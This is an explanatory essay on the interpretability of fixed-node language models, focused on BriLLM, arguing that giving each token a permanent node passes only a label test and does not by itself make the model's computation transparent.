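# Fixed word nodes and the interpretability of brain-inspired language models

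## What it means to read a network unit by unit

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The prediction is easy to read, but the millions or billions of numbers the network computes to reach it are hard to interpret. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do, mostly by searching a finished model for meaning. A few groups instead give every item of the vocabulary its own permanent part of the network, a node, before training starts. They are inspired by evidence that the brain handles particular meanings in particular places. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BriLLM*, describe one such model from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and call it fully interpretable.

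Suppose a model of this kind receives "She went to the bank to ask for a" and predicts "loan". An observer who sees the node for "bank" become active learns only that "bank" was in the text, which they could have learned by reading it. The observer can't tell from this whether the network treated the word as a financial institution or a riverbank, or whether the node's activity made "loan" more or less probable. The node may not have mattered at all, since "ask for a" might have been enough on its own.

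### Tokens, neurons and layers

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. To produce a whole paragraph, a program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The network consists of neurons. A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function (for instance, one that replaces negative sums with zero). With two inputs:

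$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation. With weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 and a constant of 0, the activation is 2. The weights start out random. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in existing text, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody chooses what a given neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

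Nearly all large language models today are transformers. A transformer first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), and leaving out some housekeeping, each layer does this:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

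Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for the $i$-th token after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward block, a set of neurons that works on each token's vector separately. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this additive structure as central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score per vocabulary item, and the scores into probabilities.

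In the example, the final token is "a", which has nothing to do with money. By the last layer, attention must have added information about banks and asking to its vector. The information that leads to "loan" is somewhere in that vector, but none of the numbers is labeled with what it represents.

### Local and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the standard definitions of the two kinds of code at issue. In a local (or localist) representation, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. ("Unit" here can mean a neuron or a node.) Four animals are enough to see the difference:

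| Animal | Local code: one unit per animal | Distributed code: "large", "lives in water" |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 |
| horse | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| herring | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| whale | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 |

With the local code, an observer who sees one active unit knows the animal. With the distributed code, an active "large" unit could mean a horse or a whale, and the observer has to check the other unit too. In return, the distributed code needs half as many units and contains some information about the animals: the whale shares one property with the horse and another with the herring, whereas the local code makes every pair of animals equally different. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, do the same with a handful of words and brackets, coding them first by one unit each and then by counts of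 vowels, consonants and other characters. (The opening and closing brackets come out identical in the second code, so the choice of properties matters.)

A distributed code can still be readable. Both units in the animals' distributed code, for example, have plain labels. A distributed code can have either of two properties that Ferrone and Zanzotto define. It is human-interpretable when each of its dimensions has a specific meaning, and decodable when the dimensions may be obscure but some procedure still recovers the original symbols.

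A code is "local" only relative to some list of things. The "large" unit is part of a distributed code for animals, but it is a local code for size. A node for "bank" is local with respect to tokens but not meanings, because the token has at least two meanings. Barez and colleagues use the same word to point out that the concept of a financial institution stays the same across contexts, while the word "bank" may or may not refer to it.

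Ordinary transformers already have a local code at the output, where each token has its own score. Marcus (2003), in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, counts output units that each correspond to a particular word as localist. Fixed-node models also use a local code in the middle of the network, where a transformer's neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Researchers have tried to undo it with sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set.

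### Labels and roles

A unit's label is what it stands for, and its role is what it does to the output. The two are easy to confuse because they match in the clearest cases. Barez and colleagues describe an imaginary neuron for "blue" that is strongly active whenever the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise. When a researcher changes its activation, the output shifts towards or away from blue-related concepts. The neuron's pattern of activity justifies its label, but only changing its activation provides evidence about its role.

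*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's "use criterion", under which a pattern of activity in a language model counts as representing something only if the model uses the information in it to perform the task. For comparison, a wall thermometer and a thermostat's sensor both carry information about a room's temperature, but the heating system uses only the sensor's information to control the boiler.

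In practice, a description of what activates a feature can miss what the feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) examined software that labels features by the inputs that activate them. Stimulating the features and watching the output showed that these labels failed to capture the features' effects. Descriptions that drew on both inputs and outputs did best. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) likewise want a description to cover both what activates a component and what happens afterwards. They regard any such description as a hypothesis until it has been tested, and complain that their own field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

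A label that a researcher infers from examples can be an artefact of those examples. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which annotators gave the same direction in a model's activations dramatically different meanings depending on the dataset they looked at. Fixed nodes avoid this risk when identifying which token a node belongs to, because the designer assigns a node to "bank" rather than inferring the match from examples. But training still determines the node's role.

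### Three notions of transparency and four tests

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that researchers were using "interpretable" for quite different properties, and distinguished three notions of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters (the weights and constants) to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges on a unique solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three notions, and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

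A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, can have one of these properties without another. Each node can carry a plain description, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", so the tree is decomposable. But Lipton argues that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, since nobody can take in the whole tree. Lipton also warns that parts that seem easy to interpret can mislead. For example, the weight that a linear model of flu risk gives to vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

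Node-level interpretability, the claim that one can understand a model's computation by knowing what each node stands for, is a claim of decomposability. It covers less than Lipton's definition asks, because a name for every node explains neither the parameters nor the calculations. To keep track of what a given model has and hasn't shown, it helps to ask four questions separately:

- Label test: does an observer know what each unit stands for?
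- Role test: does the observer know what each unit does to the output?
- Intervention test: when someone changes a unit, does the output change as the account predicts? The simplest change is ablation, which means switching the unit off.
- Size test: is the whole account small enough for a person to follow?

Barez and colleagues propose a longer scheme for judging interpretability methods, with five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. The intervention test is close to their causal validity, which they put into numbers. One of these, necessity, is the share of the model's performance on some behaviour that disappears with the ablation:

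$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the unit ablated}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}$$

If a model completes 80 of 100 sentences about banks correctly, and 60 after someone ablates the "bank" node, the node's necessity is 0.25. The human-interpretability dimension is stricter than the size test. It measures whether people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better with the explanation than without it, so a short but useless explanation would fail. Stability, which includes agreement between runs with different random seeds, has no counterpart among the four tests. Fixed nodes should be stable at least in their labels, since the designer can assign the same ones in every run.

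None of the four tests measures whether the model is right about the world. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) distinguishes faithful interpretations from correct ones. An interpretation is faithful if it tracks what the network does under interventions, and correct if its structure matches that of reality, so an observer could have a faithful interpretation of a model that is wrong about the world.

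Image classifiers can pass the label test and fail the others. Some of their units respond strongly to one class of picture and weakly to the rest, so they can be labelled. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared how selective each unit was with how much damage its ablation did. In networks for recognising handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ablating many of the highly selective units had little effect. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Someone who inferred the units' roles from their labels would often have been wrong, as the ablations would have shown. The networks also fail on size, because even with every unit labelled they have far more weights than anyone can step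 through.

If several units carry the same information, ablating only one may change nothing even though the group matters. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that ablated multiple units cumulatively, with results suggesting that selectivity is mildly beneficial. This weakens the original finding, but a clear label is still not good evidence that a unit plays an important role.

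### The inference from fixed nodes to a readable model

The case for fixed nodes comes down to a short argument:

1. Every node has a fixed meaning.
2. The computation runs through the nodes.
3. So an observer can inspect the computation.

Zhao and colleagues infer in one sentence that because every node maps to a token, processing is "transparent at all levels". This inference needs a further premise, that knowing what the nodes stand for is enough to know what happens when the computation passes through them. Without that premise, the argument shows only that the network passes the label test, which is much weaker than transparency at all levels.

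In some systems, knowing a unit's label is enough to know its role. A decision tree node labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150" performs the calculation its label describes, and in a shallow tree a doctor can follow a patient's case from top to bottom. In a fixed-node language model, the designer supplies only the names of the nodes. What a "bank" node does with its inputs depends on weights set by training, which the label doesn't describe. Hinton and colleagues warned that even when a designer has put in every connection by hand, which should be an easier case, the designer's understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

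## BriLLM: a language model with one node for each token

Zhao and colleagues chose what every node in BriLLM stands for and left the rest to training. They released a first model in March 2025 and revised the paper several times that year, changing the models and the claims but keeping the basic design. The first model was a Chinese one trained on text cut to 16 characters, according to their model card (a short description posted with the files). A later revision added an English model and raised the limit to 32 tokens. The August revision presented the brain-inspired reasoning as two principles, and in September the team added numbers for the training curve.

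### The case for full interpretability

The team calls its method Signal Fully-connected flowing, or SiFu. It has two principles. Static semantic mapping gives each token a permanent node, and dynamic signal propagation sends a signal from node to node. The team compares each node to a region of the cortex that handles particular meanings, and the signal's movement to the electrical activity that an EEG picks up through the scalp.

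Zhao and colleagues start from brain imaging by Huth and colleagues (2016), which they take to show that regions of the cortex encode meanings directly. On this view, the brain is a fully interpretable language model, whereas an ordinary language model has readable tokens only at its input and output. They then reason that thinking in language requires every word to serve as both an input and an output, so every region that encodes a word must be able to do both, and some signal must be able to reach any region at any time. They offer this last step as a hypothesis about the brain, and SiFu is their attempt to build a network that works this way.

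They offer very little argument for the step from this design to interpretability. In the first model card, they credit BriLLM with "the interpretability of all nodes", in contrast to models that are interpretable only at the input and output ends. In a later revision, they write that the design "inherently renders the model interpretable" because the user defines what each node means. They add in the same sentence that a node's meaning is distinct from the structural properties of the graph, which is a bigger concession than it looks. In August, they extended the claim to "cognitive traceability", meaning that an observer should be able to trace a model's mistake to the path the signal took. They say that working out what a transformer's parameters do, by contrast, takes a dedicated analysis.

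If users can decide what a node means, a node could stand for something other than a word, such as a unit of another kind of data. The team thinks this would make it natural to combine language with other senses. The released models have only text nodes.

### From the first token to the next

The signal in BriLLM is a list of 32 numbers, one for each neuron in a node. It passes through the nodes of the input tokens in the order of the text, and the connection, or edge, from one node to the next changes it. Edges have a direction, so the edge from "dog" to "love" is separate from the edge from "love" to "dog".

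The starting signal, $e_0$, is 32 ones, whatever the text. At the first token, $u_1$, the model adds that token's own bias (a list of 32 learned constants) and a position code:

$$e_1 = \text{GeLU}(e_0 + b_{u_1} + PE_0)$$

The position code $PE$ is a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that differs from one place in the sequence to the next. GeLU is a function applied to each number separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. To get from the $i$-th token, $u$, to the one after it, $v$, the model uses the edge between them:

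$$e_{i+1} = \text{GeLU}(W_{u,v}\,e_i + b_{u,v} + PE_i)$$

Here $W_{u,v}$ is a 32-by-32 matrix of weights that combines the 32 incoming numbers into 32 new ones. The matrix and the bias are specific to this pair of tokens.

After $m$ tokens the model has produced $m$ signals, and it averages them:

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} A_k e_k, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_m)$$

The softmax function turns the learned numbers $\alpha_k$ into positive weights that add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues say this lets the model "attend" to all earlier tokens, but this mechanism is much simpler than attention in a transformer, which computes its weights from the content of the text. BriLLM has one learned number per position, so the third token gets the same weight in every sentence of a given length, whether it is "the" or "bank".

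Finally, the model sends the averaged signal along the edges from the last token, $u_m$, to every node $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$E_v = \text{GeLU}(W_{u_m,v}\,\mathcal{E} + b_{u_m,v} + PE_m)$$

BriLLM predicts the token whose node receives the largest signal. The team measures a signal's size by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared components, and calls this energy.

The team illustrates the idea with the path "dog → love → meat", where "meat" competes against "apple" and "iron". A version with two neurons per node is small enough to do by hand. Ignore the position codes, treat GeLU as leaving positive numbers alone, and suppose training has produced these (invented) values:

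1. The signal starts as (1, 1). The bias for "dog" is (1, 0), so the signal becomes (2, 1).
2. The edge from "dog" to "love" doubles the second number, which gives (2, 2).
3. With equal position weights, the average of (2, 1) and (2, 2) is (2, 1.5).
4. The edge from "love" to "meat" doubles the second number again, giving (2, 3), with a norm of about 3.6.
5. The edge from "love" to "iron" halves both numbers, giving (1, 0.75), with a norm of 1.25.

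"Meat" wins. The two edges received the same signal, so the difference came entirely from what each of them did to it.

BriLLM uses earlier tokens in a narrower way than the team's original general formula for SiFu. In that formula, every earlier token has its own edge to the candidate, so "dog" could affect the prediction of "meat" directly. In BriLLM as built, earlier tokens affect the prediction only through the average, which always passes along the last token's edges. The team reports that a richer set of position weights might help with long sequences.

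### How the edges learn

Training compares these norms with the text. For each sequence, the program builds a temporary network that joins the nodes of the input tokens in order, and then connects the last one to all the candidates. A softmax turns the candidates' norms into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalizes a low probability for the token $v^*$ that really came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{\exp\lVert E_{v^*}\rVert}{\sum_v \exp\lVert E_v\rVert}$$

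If "meat" and "iron" were the only candidates in the example, "meat" would get a probability of about 0.91 and the loss would be about 0.09. Training reduces the loss by raising the norm at the correct node relative to the others. It also adjusts edges earlier in the path, so the edge from "dog" to "love" changes partly according to how well it prepares the signal for "meat". For long sequences, the team interrupts this backward pass at fixed intervals to keep training feasible.

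Each sequence needs its own arrangement of edges, which makes it hard to process many at once. Zhao and colleagues list this among the model's weaknesses. Another weakness is the amount of computation needed to compare all the candidates. With 4,000 tokens and 32 neurons per node, each prediction takes about 4,000 × 32 × 32, or 4.1 million, multiplications. The total grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the length. However, BriLLM's total also grows in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. The team suggests reducing the work by comparing each candidate only with relevant rivals.

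### Sixteen million edges

A vocabulary of 4,000 tokens has 4,000 × 4,000 ordered pairs, counting each token paired with itself. Each pair has an edge with a matrix and a bias:

$$4{,}000 \times 4{,}000 \times (32 \times 32 + 32) = 16{,}896{,}000{,}000$$

That is about 16.9 billion learned numbers. The first release really was this large. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the BriLLM account posted two files of 33.8 gigabytes each, which is what 16.9 billion numbers take up at four bytes apiece. (The paper's conclusion has a different formula for the size, which would give 17.9 billion. It appears to be a slip.)

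Nearly all of these numbers belong to edges, each of which has 1,024 in its matrix and 32 in its bias. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call the bias the "primary learnable parameter", and say that it filters signals rather than encoding meaning. They therefore argue that SiFu is not representation learning, the usual approach in which a network learns its own internal code for its inputs. It is hard to see why this argument should leave out the matrix, which holds 97% of each edge's numbers.

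Most pairs of tokens seldom or never occur next to each other, so most edges have little to learn from. In the later models, the rare pairs share one default matrix that training never updates. This is how the team gets from 16.9 billion to the "1B" and "2B" of the headline sizes. The last two rows below follow from dividing the team's totals by 1,056 numbers per edge:

| | Chinese model | English model |
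|---|---|---|
| Size with all edges separate | 16.90 billion | 16.90 billion |
| Size with a shared default | 2.19 billion | 0.96 billion |
| Share remaining | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Edges with their own numbers | about 2.1 million | about 0.9 million |
| Such edges per token, on average | about 520 | about 230 |

So a typical English token has its own edges to about 230 possible successors and uses the default for the other 3,770. If the default covers the bias as well as the matrix, those 3,770 candidates all receive the same signal and get the same score. The model then cannot rank them by how well they fit the sentence.

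Context length doesn't affect the count, since a longer text uses more of the same edges. The team therefore describes the possible context as unlimited, but concedes that in practice the model predicts poorly beyond the lengths it trained on. The averaging step is one likely reason, because a model trained on 32-token sequences never learns a weight for a 40th position.

The August revision projects a larger model with 100 to 200 billion parameters. The figure of 40,000 tokens refers to this model's "contexts" in the abstract but to its vocabulary in the section on scaling. It makes sense only as a vocabulary size. Ten times as many tokens means a hundred times as many pairs, or about 1.69 trillion parameters before any sharing. Keeping between 5.7% and 13.0% of them, as in the present models, leaves roughly 96 to 220 billion, close to the team's range. The projection seems to assume that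 the share of common pairs would stay about the same in a much larger vocabulary. It may not, since the same amount of text would be spread over a hundred times as many pairs.

### Training and sample completions

Zhao and colleagues trained the two later models on the Chinese and English Wikipedias, using over 100 million tokens from each. They ran 1,500 training steps on eight A800 graphics processors. As evidence, they report a training loss curve and two tables of completions.

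The loss fell throughout training. The September revision gives it as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which went from 604.16 to 2.18. At 2.18, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. This shows that edges and norms can be trained to predict text, which wasn't obvious in advance. But the figure is for training text, and the Chinese model has roughly 20 parameters for every token it trained on and the English model about 10, so both have plenty of capacity to memorize.

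The Chinese completions seem to be at least partly memorized. Given the equivalent of "Argentine tango originated in", the start of a sentence from the training set, the model added "Argentina or Uruguay", which is fluent and correct. It did much worse on test prompts. It completed 《南征北战》是, the title of a war film followed by "is", with the equivalent of "located in Shantou, Guangdong Province". Wikipedia articles about places often begin this way, and the model had produced the same pattern correctly for a school in the training set.

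Still, the Chinese model's continuations depend on more than the last character. Two of the training prompts are six characters long and end in 是 ("is"). One names the former residence of Yuan Naikuan, and the model continues with the Qing dynasty. The other names a metro station, and the model continues with Guangzhou Metro Line 2. The last token and its position are the same in both, so the final step uses the same edges, biases, position code and averaging weights. Only the signals from the earlier characters can explain the different continuations. This is a small piece of evidence that the signal carries usable information about context, though for training sentences that information could be helping the model recall the exact text.

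The English samples are worse, even on training prompts. One reads "In frogs, the hind legs are larger than taxation arrangements and terms". For the test prompt "The islands have", the model produces "been cultivated less than form of". Fragments also recur after unrelated prompts. The non-word "misconstd" appears after prompts about frogs, Richard Feynman, heavy elements and a company called Atlas-Imperial. Perhaps a few strong edges determine the next token almost regardless of the preceding text.

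A low training perplexity is compatible with some of this. At a perplexity of 2.18, the correct token gets a probability of about 0.46 on average (a geometric mean), so a run of ten tokens will often diverge from the original sentence. After that, the signal follows a path that may never have occurred in training. But a good language model usually continues with a different sensible sentence, and the English BriLLM mostly doesn't.

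### The comparison with GPT-1

In the revision that introduced the English model, Zhao and colleagues say that BriLLM's performance "already matches GPT-1", OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. In September they make the narrower claim that BriLLM replicates GPT-1's core ability to continue a sequence. They support neither claim with scores for the two models on the same test.

A fair comparison of BriLLM with GPT-1 would require a new test, because the two were trained differently. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-1, training it further on individual tasks such as answering questions, and measured how well it did on each. The published BriLLM models have had only the first stage of training, next-token prediction. The team could have compared the two on that alone, for instance by measuring how well each predicts the same unseen Wikipedia articles. Without such a test, readers can judge BriLLM only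 by its samples, and few of the English ones stay coherent for more than a few words. The models also differ in size. GPT-1 had about 117 million parameters, while the English BriLLM has about eight times as many and the Chinese one nearly nineteen times as many.

The team attributes the modest settings of these early models to limited computing resources, and expects longer training to extend the range of good predictions without enlarging the model. That could be right. A weak first model doesn't prove that the design can't work, and larger models of the same kind soon overtook GPT-1. But nobody has yet shown the nodes to be readable in a model that writes well, where readable nodes would be most useful.

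### Interpretability experiments

The BriLLM paper reports no experiments that test interpretability. Zhao and colleagues don't ablate a node and measure the effect, trace a wrong prediction to its cause, or ask whether people who can see the nodes predict the model's behaviour better than people who can't. They also offer no proof, and they state in a NeurIPS conference checklist attached to one of the revisions that the paper has no theoretical results. The claim of full interpretability therefore rests on the design alone, and it addresses only one of the four tests, the label test.

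The experiments wouldn't have been hard to start, because the weights of the first release are public and the samples contain many errors to trace. Someone could take the frog sentence, list the norms of all 4,000 candidates after "than", and see how far ahead "taxation" was. They could then remove the earlier signals from the average one at a time to find which mattered, or check whether "misconstd" is chosen because of a few unusually strong edges.

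The team's own code gives some reason to look at more than the nodes. The program for running the first release, on the model card by Zhao and colleagues, converts the prompt into pairs of neighbouring characters joined by an arrow, and each pair picks out an edge. A prompt of seven characters becomes six pairs.

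## What the equations let an observer read from the nodes

That list of pairs only restates the prompt. An observer could write it down before running the model, and it would be the same with random weights. But it also indexes the edges, so the observer can use it to find the 1,056 numbers the model uses at each step.

After the last token, the observer also gets a ranking of all 4,000 candidates by norm. They can get the same ranking at every step by cutting the text off after each token, and see, for example, where "loan" overtakes "water". This is useful, but any next-token predictor offers it, since a transformer's output scores also rank labelled tokens. The labels cover the model's inputs and outputs, but not the 32 numbers that make up the signal between them.

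### One node, two predictions

A small invented example shows how much can depend on the signal. Let each signal have two numbers, make the edges linear (no GeLU), and leave out the biases, the position codes and the averaging. Suppose the signal arrives at "bank" as (1, 0) after "river" and as (0, 1) after "savings". The edge from "bank" to "water" doubles the first number and drops the second, and the edge to "loan" does the reverse:

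$$W_{\text{bank},\text{water}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{bank},\text{loan}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | After "river" | After "savings" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal at "bank" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Signal at "water" | (2, 0), norm 2 | (0, 0), norm 0 |
| Signal at "loan" | (0, 0), norm 0 | (0, 2), norm 2 |

If these are the only candidates, the softmax gives the winner a probability of about 0.88. The same node is active in both cases, but the predictions are opposite.

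An observer can't determine the model's prediction from the node labels and the path alone, even though the path includes "river" or "savings". Suppose training had swapped the two edges into "bank", so that "river" led to (0, 1) and "savings" to (1, 0). Every node would keep its label and every text its path, but the model would now predict "loan" after "river bank". An observer with only the labels and paths couldn't distinguish this model from the original. They would probably guess "water" for both, because they know English, and they would be wrong about the swapped model.

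An observer who could see the signals in the original model would soon work out that the first number stands for riverbanks and the second for financial institutions. Training won't necessarily produce such a simple code. If we rotate every signal by 45 degrees and adjust the edges to match, "bank" receives (0.71, 0.71) after "river" and (−0.71, 0.71) after "savings". The edge to "water" now turns a signal $(x, y)$ into $(x+y,\ x+y)$, and the edge to "loan" turns it into $(x-y,\ y-x)$. The norms are still 2 and 0, so the predictions haven't changed, but one sense now corresponds to the sum of the two numbers and the other to their difference. Neither neuron stands for a sense on its own. The first neuron, for instance, is at 0 both when neither sense is present and when both are equally strong.

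Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Input Switched Affine Networks* that this kind of rotation leaves the computation unchanged only in a linear network. A function like GeLU acts on each number separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. This might push BriLLM towards codes in which single neurons have meanings, but it doesn't force BriLLM to use them. If the biases raise both numbers by 5, the rotated code passes through GeLU almost unchanged, and the next edge's bias can cancel the increase.

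### An ordinary recurrent network as a special case

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, at each step. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the standard update as

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hx}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1} + b_h)$$

The tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. When the inputs are tokens, $x_t$ can be a list of zeros with a single 1 in the current token's place. Multiplying it by $W_{hx}$ then picks out that token's own column of learned numbers.

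BriLLM's update turns into this one if all edges share a single matrix $W$ and the bias depends only on the arriving token $v$. Zhao and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it takes only a substitution in their equation. With $c_v$ for the bias:

$$e_{i+1} = \text{GeLU}(W e_i + c_v + PE_i)$$

This is the recurrence of an ordinary recurrent network, except that it uses GeLU instead of tanh and adds a position code, and $c_v$ is the token's column. The match covers only the recurrence, because BriLLM would still average its signals and rank candidates by norm. Every node in this version keeps its permanent label, but permanent labels are not enough to make a computation transparent. Each column in an ordinary recurrent network also belongs to a known token, and those networks are not transparent.

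In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The networks were GRUs, a common recurrent type with gates that control how much of the hidden state each step overwrites. Even on this very simple task, where the researchers knew every input and correct output, they still had to find out how the hidden state stored the symbols. They guessed at a code, replaced the part of the state that should hold a given symbol, and checked whether the network then repeated the new symbol.

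Networks with 1,024 neurons stored the symbol for each position along its own set of directions, and replacements along those directions worked with 100% accuracy. The same method scored 0% on networks with 48 or 64 neurons, although these networks repeated 95% and 97% of the sequences correctly. They had learned to store the symbols at different scales, roughly as if the first symbol's numbers were in the hundreds and the second's in the tens. Replacements designed for this code worked 83% and 87% of the time. BriLLM's signal has 32 numbers, fewer than any of these hidden states. BriLLM has no gates, so it may use another code, but an observer couldn't tell which one from its labels.

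Knowing the exact process a network has learned to imitate isn't always enough to explain how the network does it. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain recurrent networks of 50 to 200 neurons to imitate simple random processes with two to five hidden states and three output symbols. Without input, a network's activity always settled at a single point, rather than at a separate point for each hidden state, as one might expect. When the team fed in random noise, which the networks needed to produce varied output, the activity circled along closed orbits. A small group of "kick neurons" started the jumps between the slow parts of an orbit. The team confirmed the role of these neurons by intervening on them, but still describes a full understanding of such dynamics as an open problem.

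The real BriLLM has many different matrices, but they don't show what information the signal carries. Sutskever and colleagues considered a similar network, with one matrix per character where BriLLM has one per ordered pair of tokens. They wanted the same character to have different effects in different contexts. After "fix" or "break", for example, the hidden state could record that the text so far may be the stem of a verb. An "i" would then make "n" more likely, as in "fixing" or "breaking". Neither the label "i" nor its matrix would reveal that the hidden state contained this information about the stem.

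### Premises that make the inference valid

For some systems, an observer really can get from labelled nodes to a readable computation. The argument needs three more premises:

- **Complete labels:** the labels exhaust the state. Once the observer knows which node is active, nothing else about the model's current condition affects what it does next.
- **Readable edges:** each edge is simple enough that a person can see what it does.
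- **Few parts:** only a small number of parts bear on each output.

If all three conditions hold, the observer can name the current state, look up what follows from it and combine the results by hand. BriLLM doesn't have complete labels, because different signals can reach the same node. Its edges aren't readable either, because each has 1,056 numbers and a nonlinear function.

Explaining a prediction involves far fewer parameters in BriLLM than in a standard transformer, which uses nearly all of its weights for every prediction. To explain why the model ranked one candidate above another after a ten-token text, the observer needs the nine edges within the text and the two edges to the candidates. These edges contain about 11,600 numbers, and the first token's bias and the position weights add a few dozen more. Nobody could follow that many by hand, but they are a tiny share of the model's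 16.9 billion.

A first-order Markov chain has both complete labels and readable edges. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov chain as a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. For text, the simplest version is a table of how likely each word is to follow another. The state is the last word, and a single probability fully describes each edge. If "loan" follows "bank" 3 times in 100, the edge from "bank" to "loan" is 0.03.

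But this chain makes the same prediction after "river bank" as after "savings bank", because both end in the state "bank". Giving every pair of words its own node would separate the two phrases and keep the labels complete, but a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens would require 16 million nodes. Using one more word of context would require a node for every triple, or 64 billion. A text of 100 million tokens, about the size of BriLLM's training data, contains at most 100 million different triples, so at least 99.8% of those nodes would never be used.

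Zekri and colleagues prove that any language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are whole sequences of tokens. They built the chain's table of transition probabilities for a toy model with two tokens and a maximum length of three by prompting it with each of the 14 possible sequences. For GPT-3, the table would have about $10^{9632}$ non-zero entries, compared with roughly $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text. Every state has a perfect label, the text so far, but such labels don't make a model transparent. Even the 14-row table gives only the toy model's predictions and doesn't show how the network computes them.

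BriLLM keeps the number of nodes at 4,000 by carrying context in the signal. If the node labels described its whole state, it would have to make the same prediction after "river bank" and "savings bank", as the first-order chain does. Any information it uses to distinguish the two phrases is in the unlabeled part of the state.

### Keeping the context but making the edges linear

Foerster and colleagues took a different approach to readability. In their input-switched affine network, each token selects its own matrix and bias, and the network applies no nonlinear function:

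$$h_t = W_{x_t}h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

The hidden state has no labels here either. But because the update is linear, one can multiply it out. After three tokens, with $W_1$ and $b_1$ for the first token's matrix and bias, and so on, the state is

$$h_3 = W_3W_2W_1h_0 + W_3W_2b_1 + W_3b_2 + b_3$$

The first term comes from the starting state $h_0$. Each of the others is one token's bias multiplied by the later tokens' matrices. The scores for the next token are a linear function of $h_3$, so each score is also an exact sum of one contribution per token, plus constants.

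Foerster and colleagues used this to explain a prediction in a model that processes text one character at a time. The next character after "annual reve" could be "n", as in "revenue", or "r", as in "reverse". The model predicted "n", but would have predicted "r" without the contributions from "annual". The team could calculate exactly how much each earlier character had added to the score of each candidate.

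This stops working when a nonlinear function is involved. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero. Together they produce 1. Separately they would produce 3 and 0, which add to 3. The second token lowers the result by 2 if the first is present and has no effect if it isn't, so no single number describes its contribution.

Removing GeLU alone wouldn't make BriLLM's scores separable into individual contributions, because BriLLM scores candidates by the norm of a signal, and the norm of a sum generally isn't the sum of the norms. For example, contributions of (3, 0) and (0, 4) have norms of 3 and 4, but their sum has a norm of 5. A separable BriLLM would also need a linear score. The result would be close to the input-switched network that Foerster and colleagues proposed as future work, which selects its matrices by pairs of characters or words.

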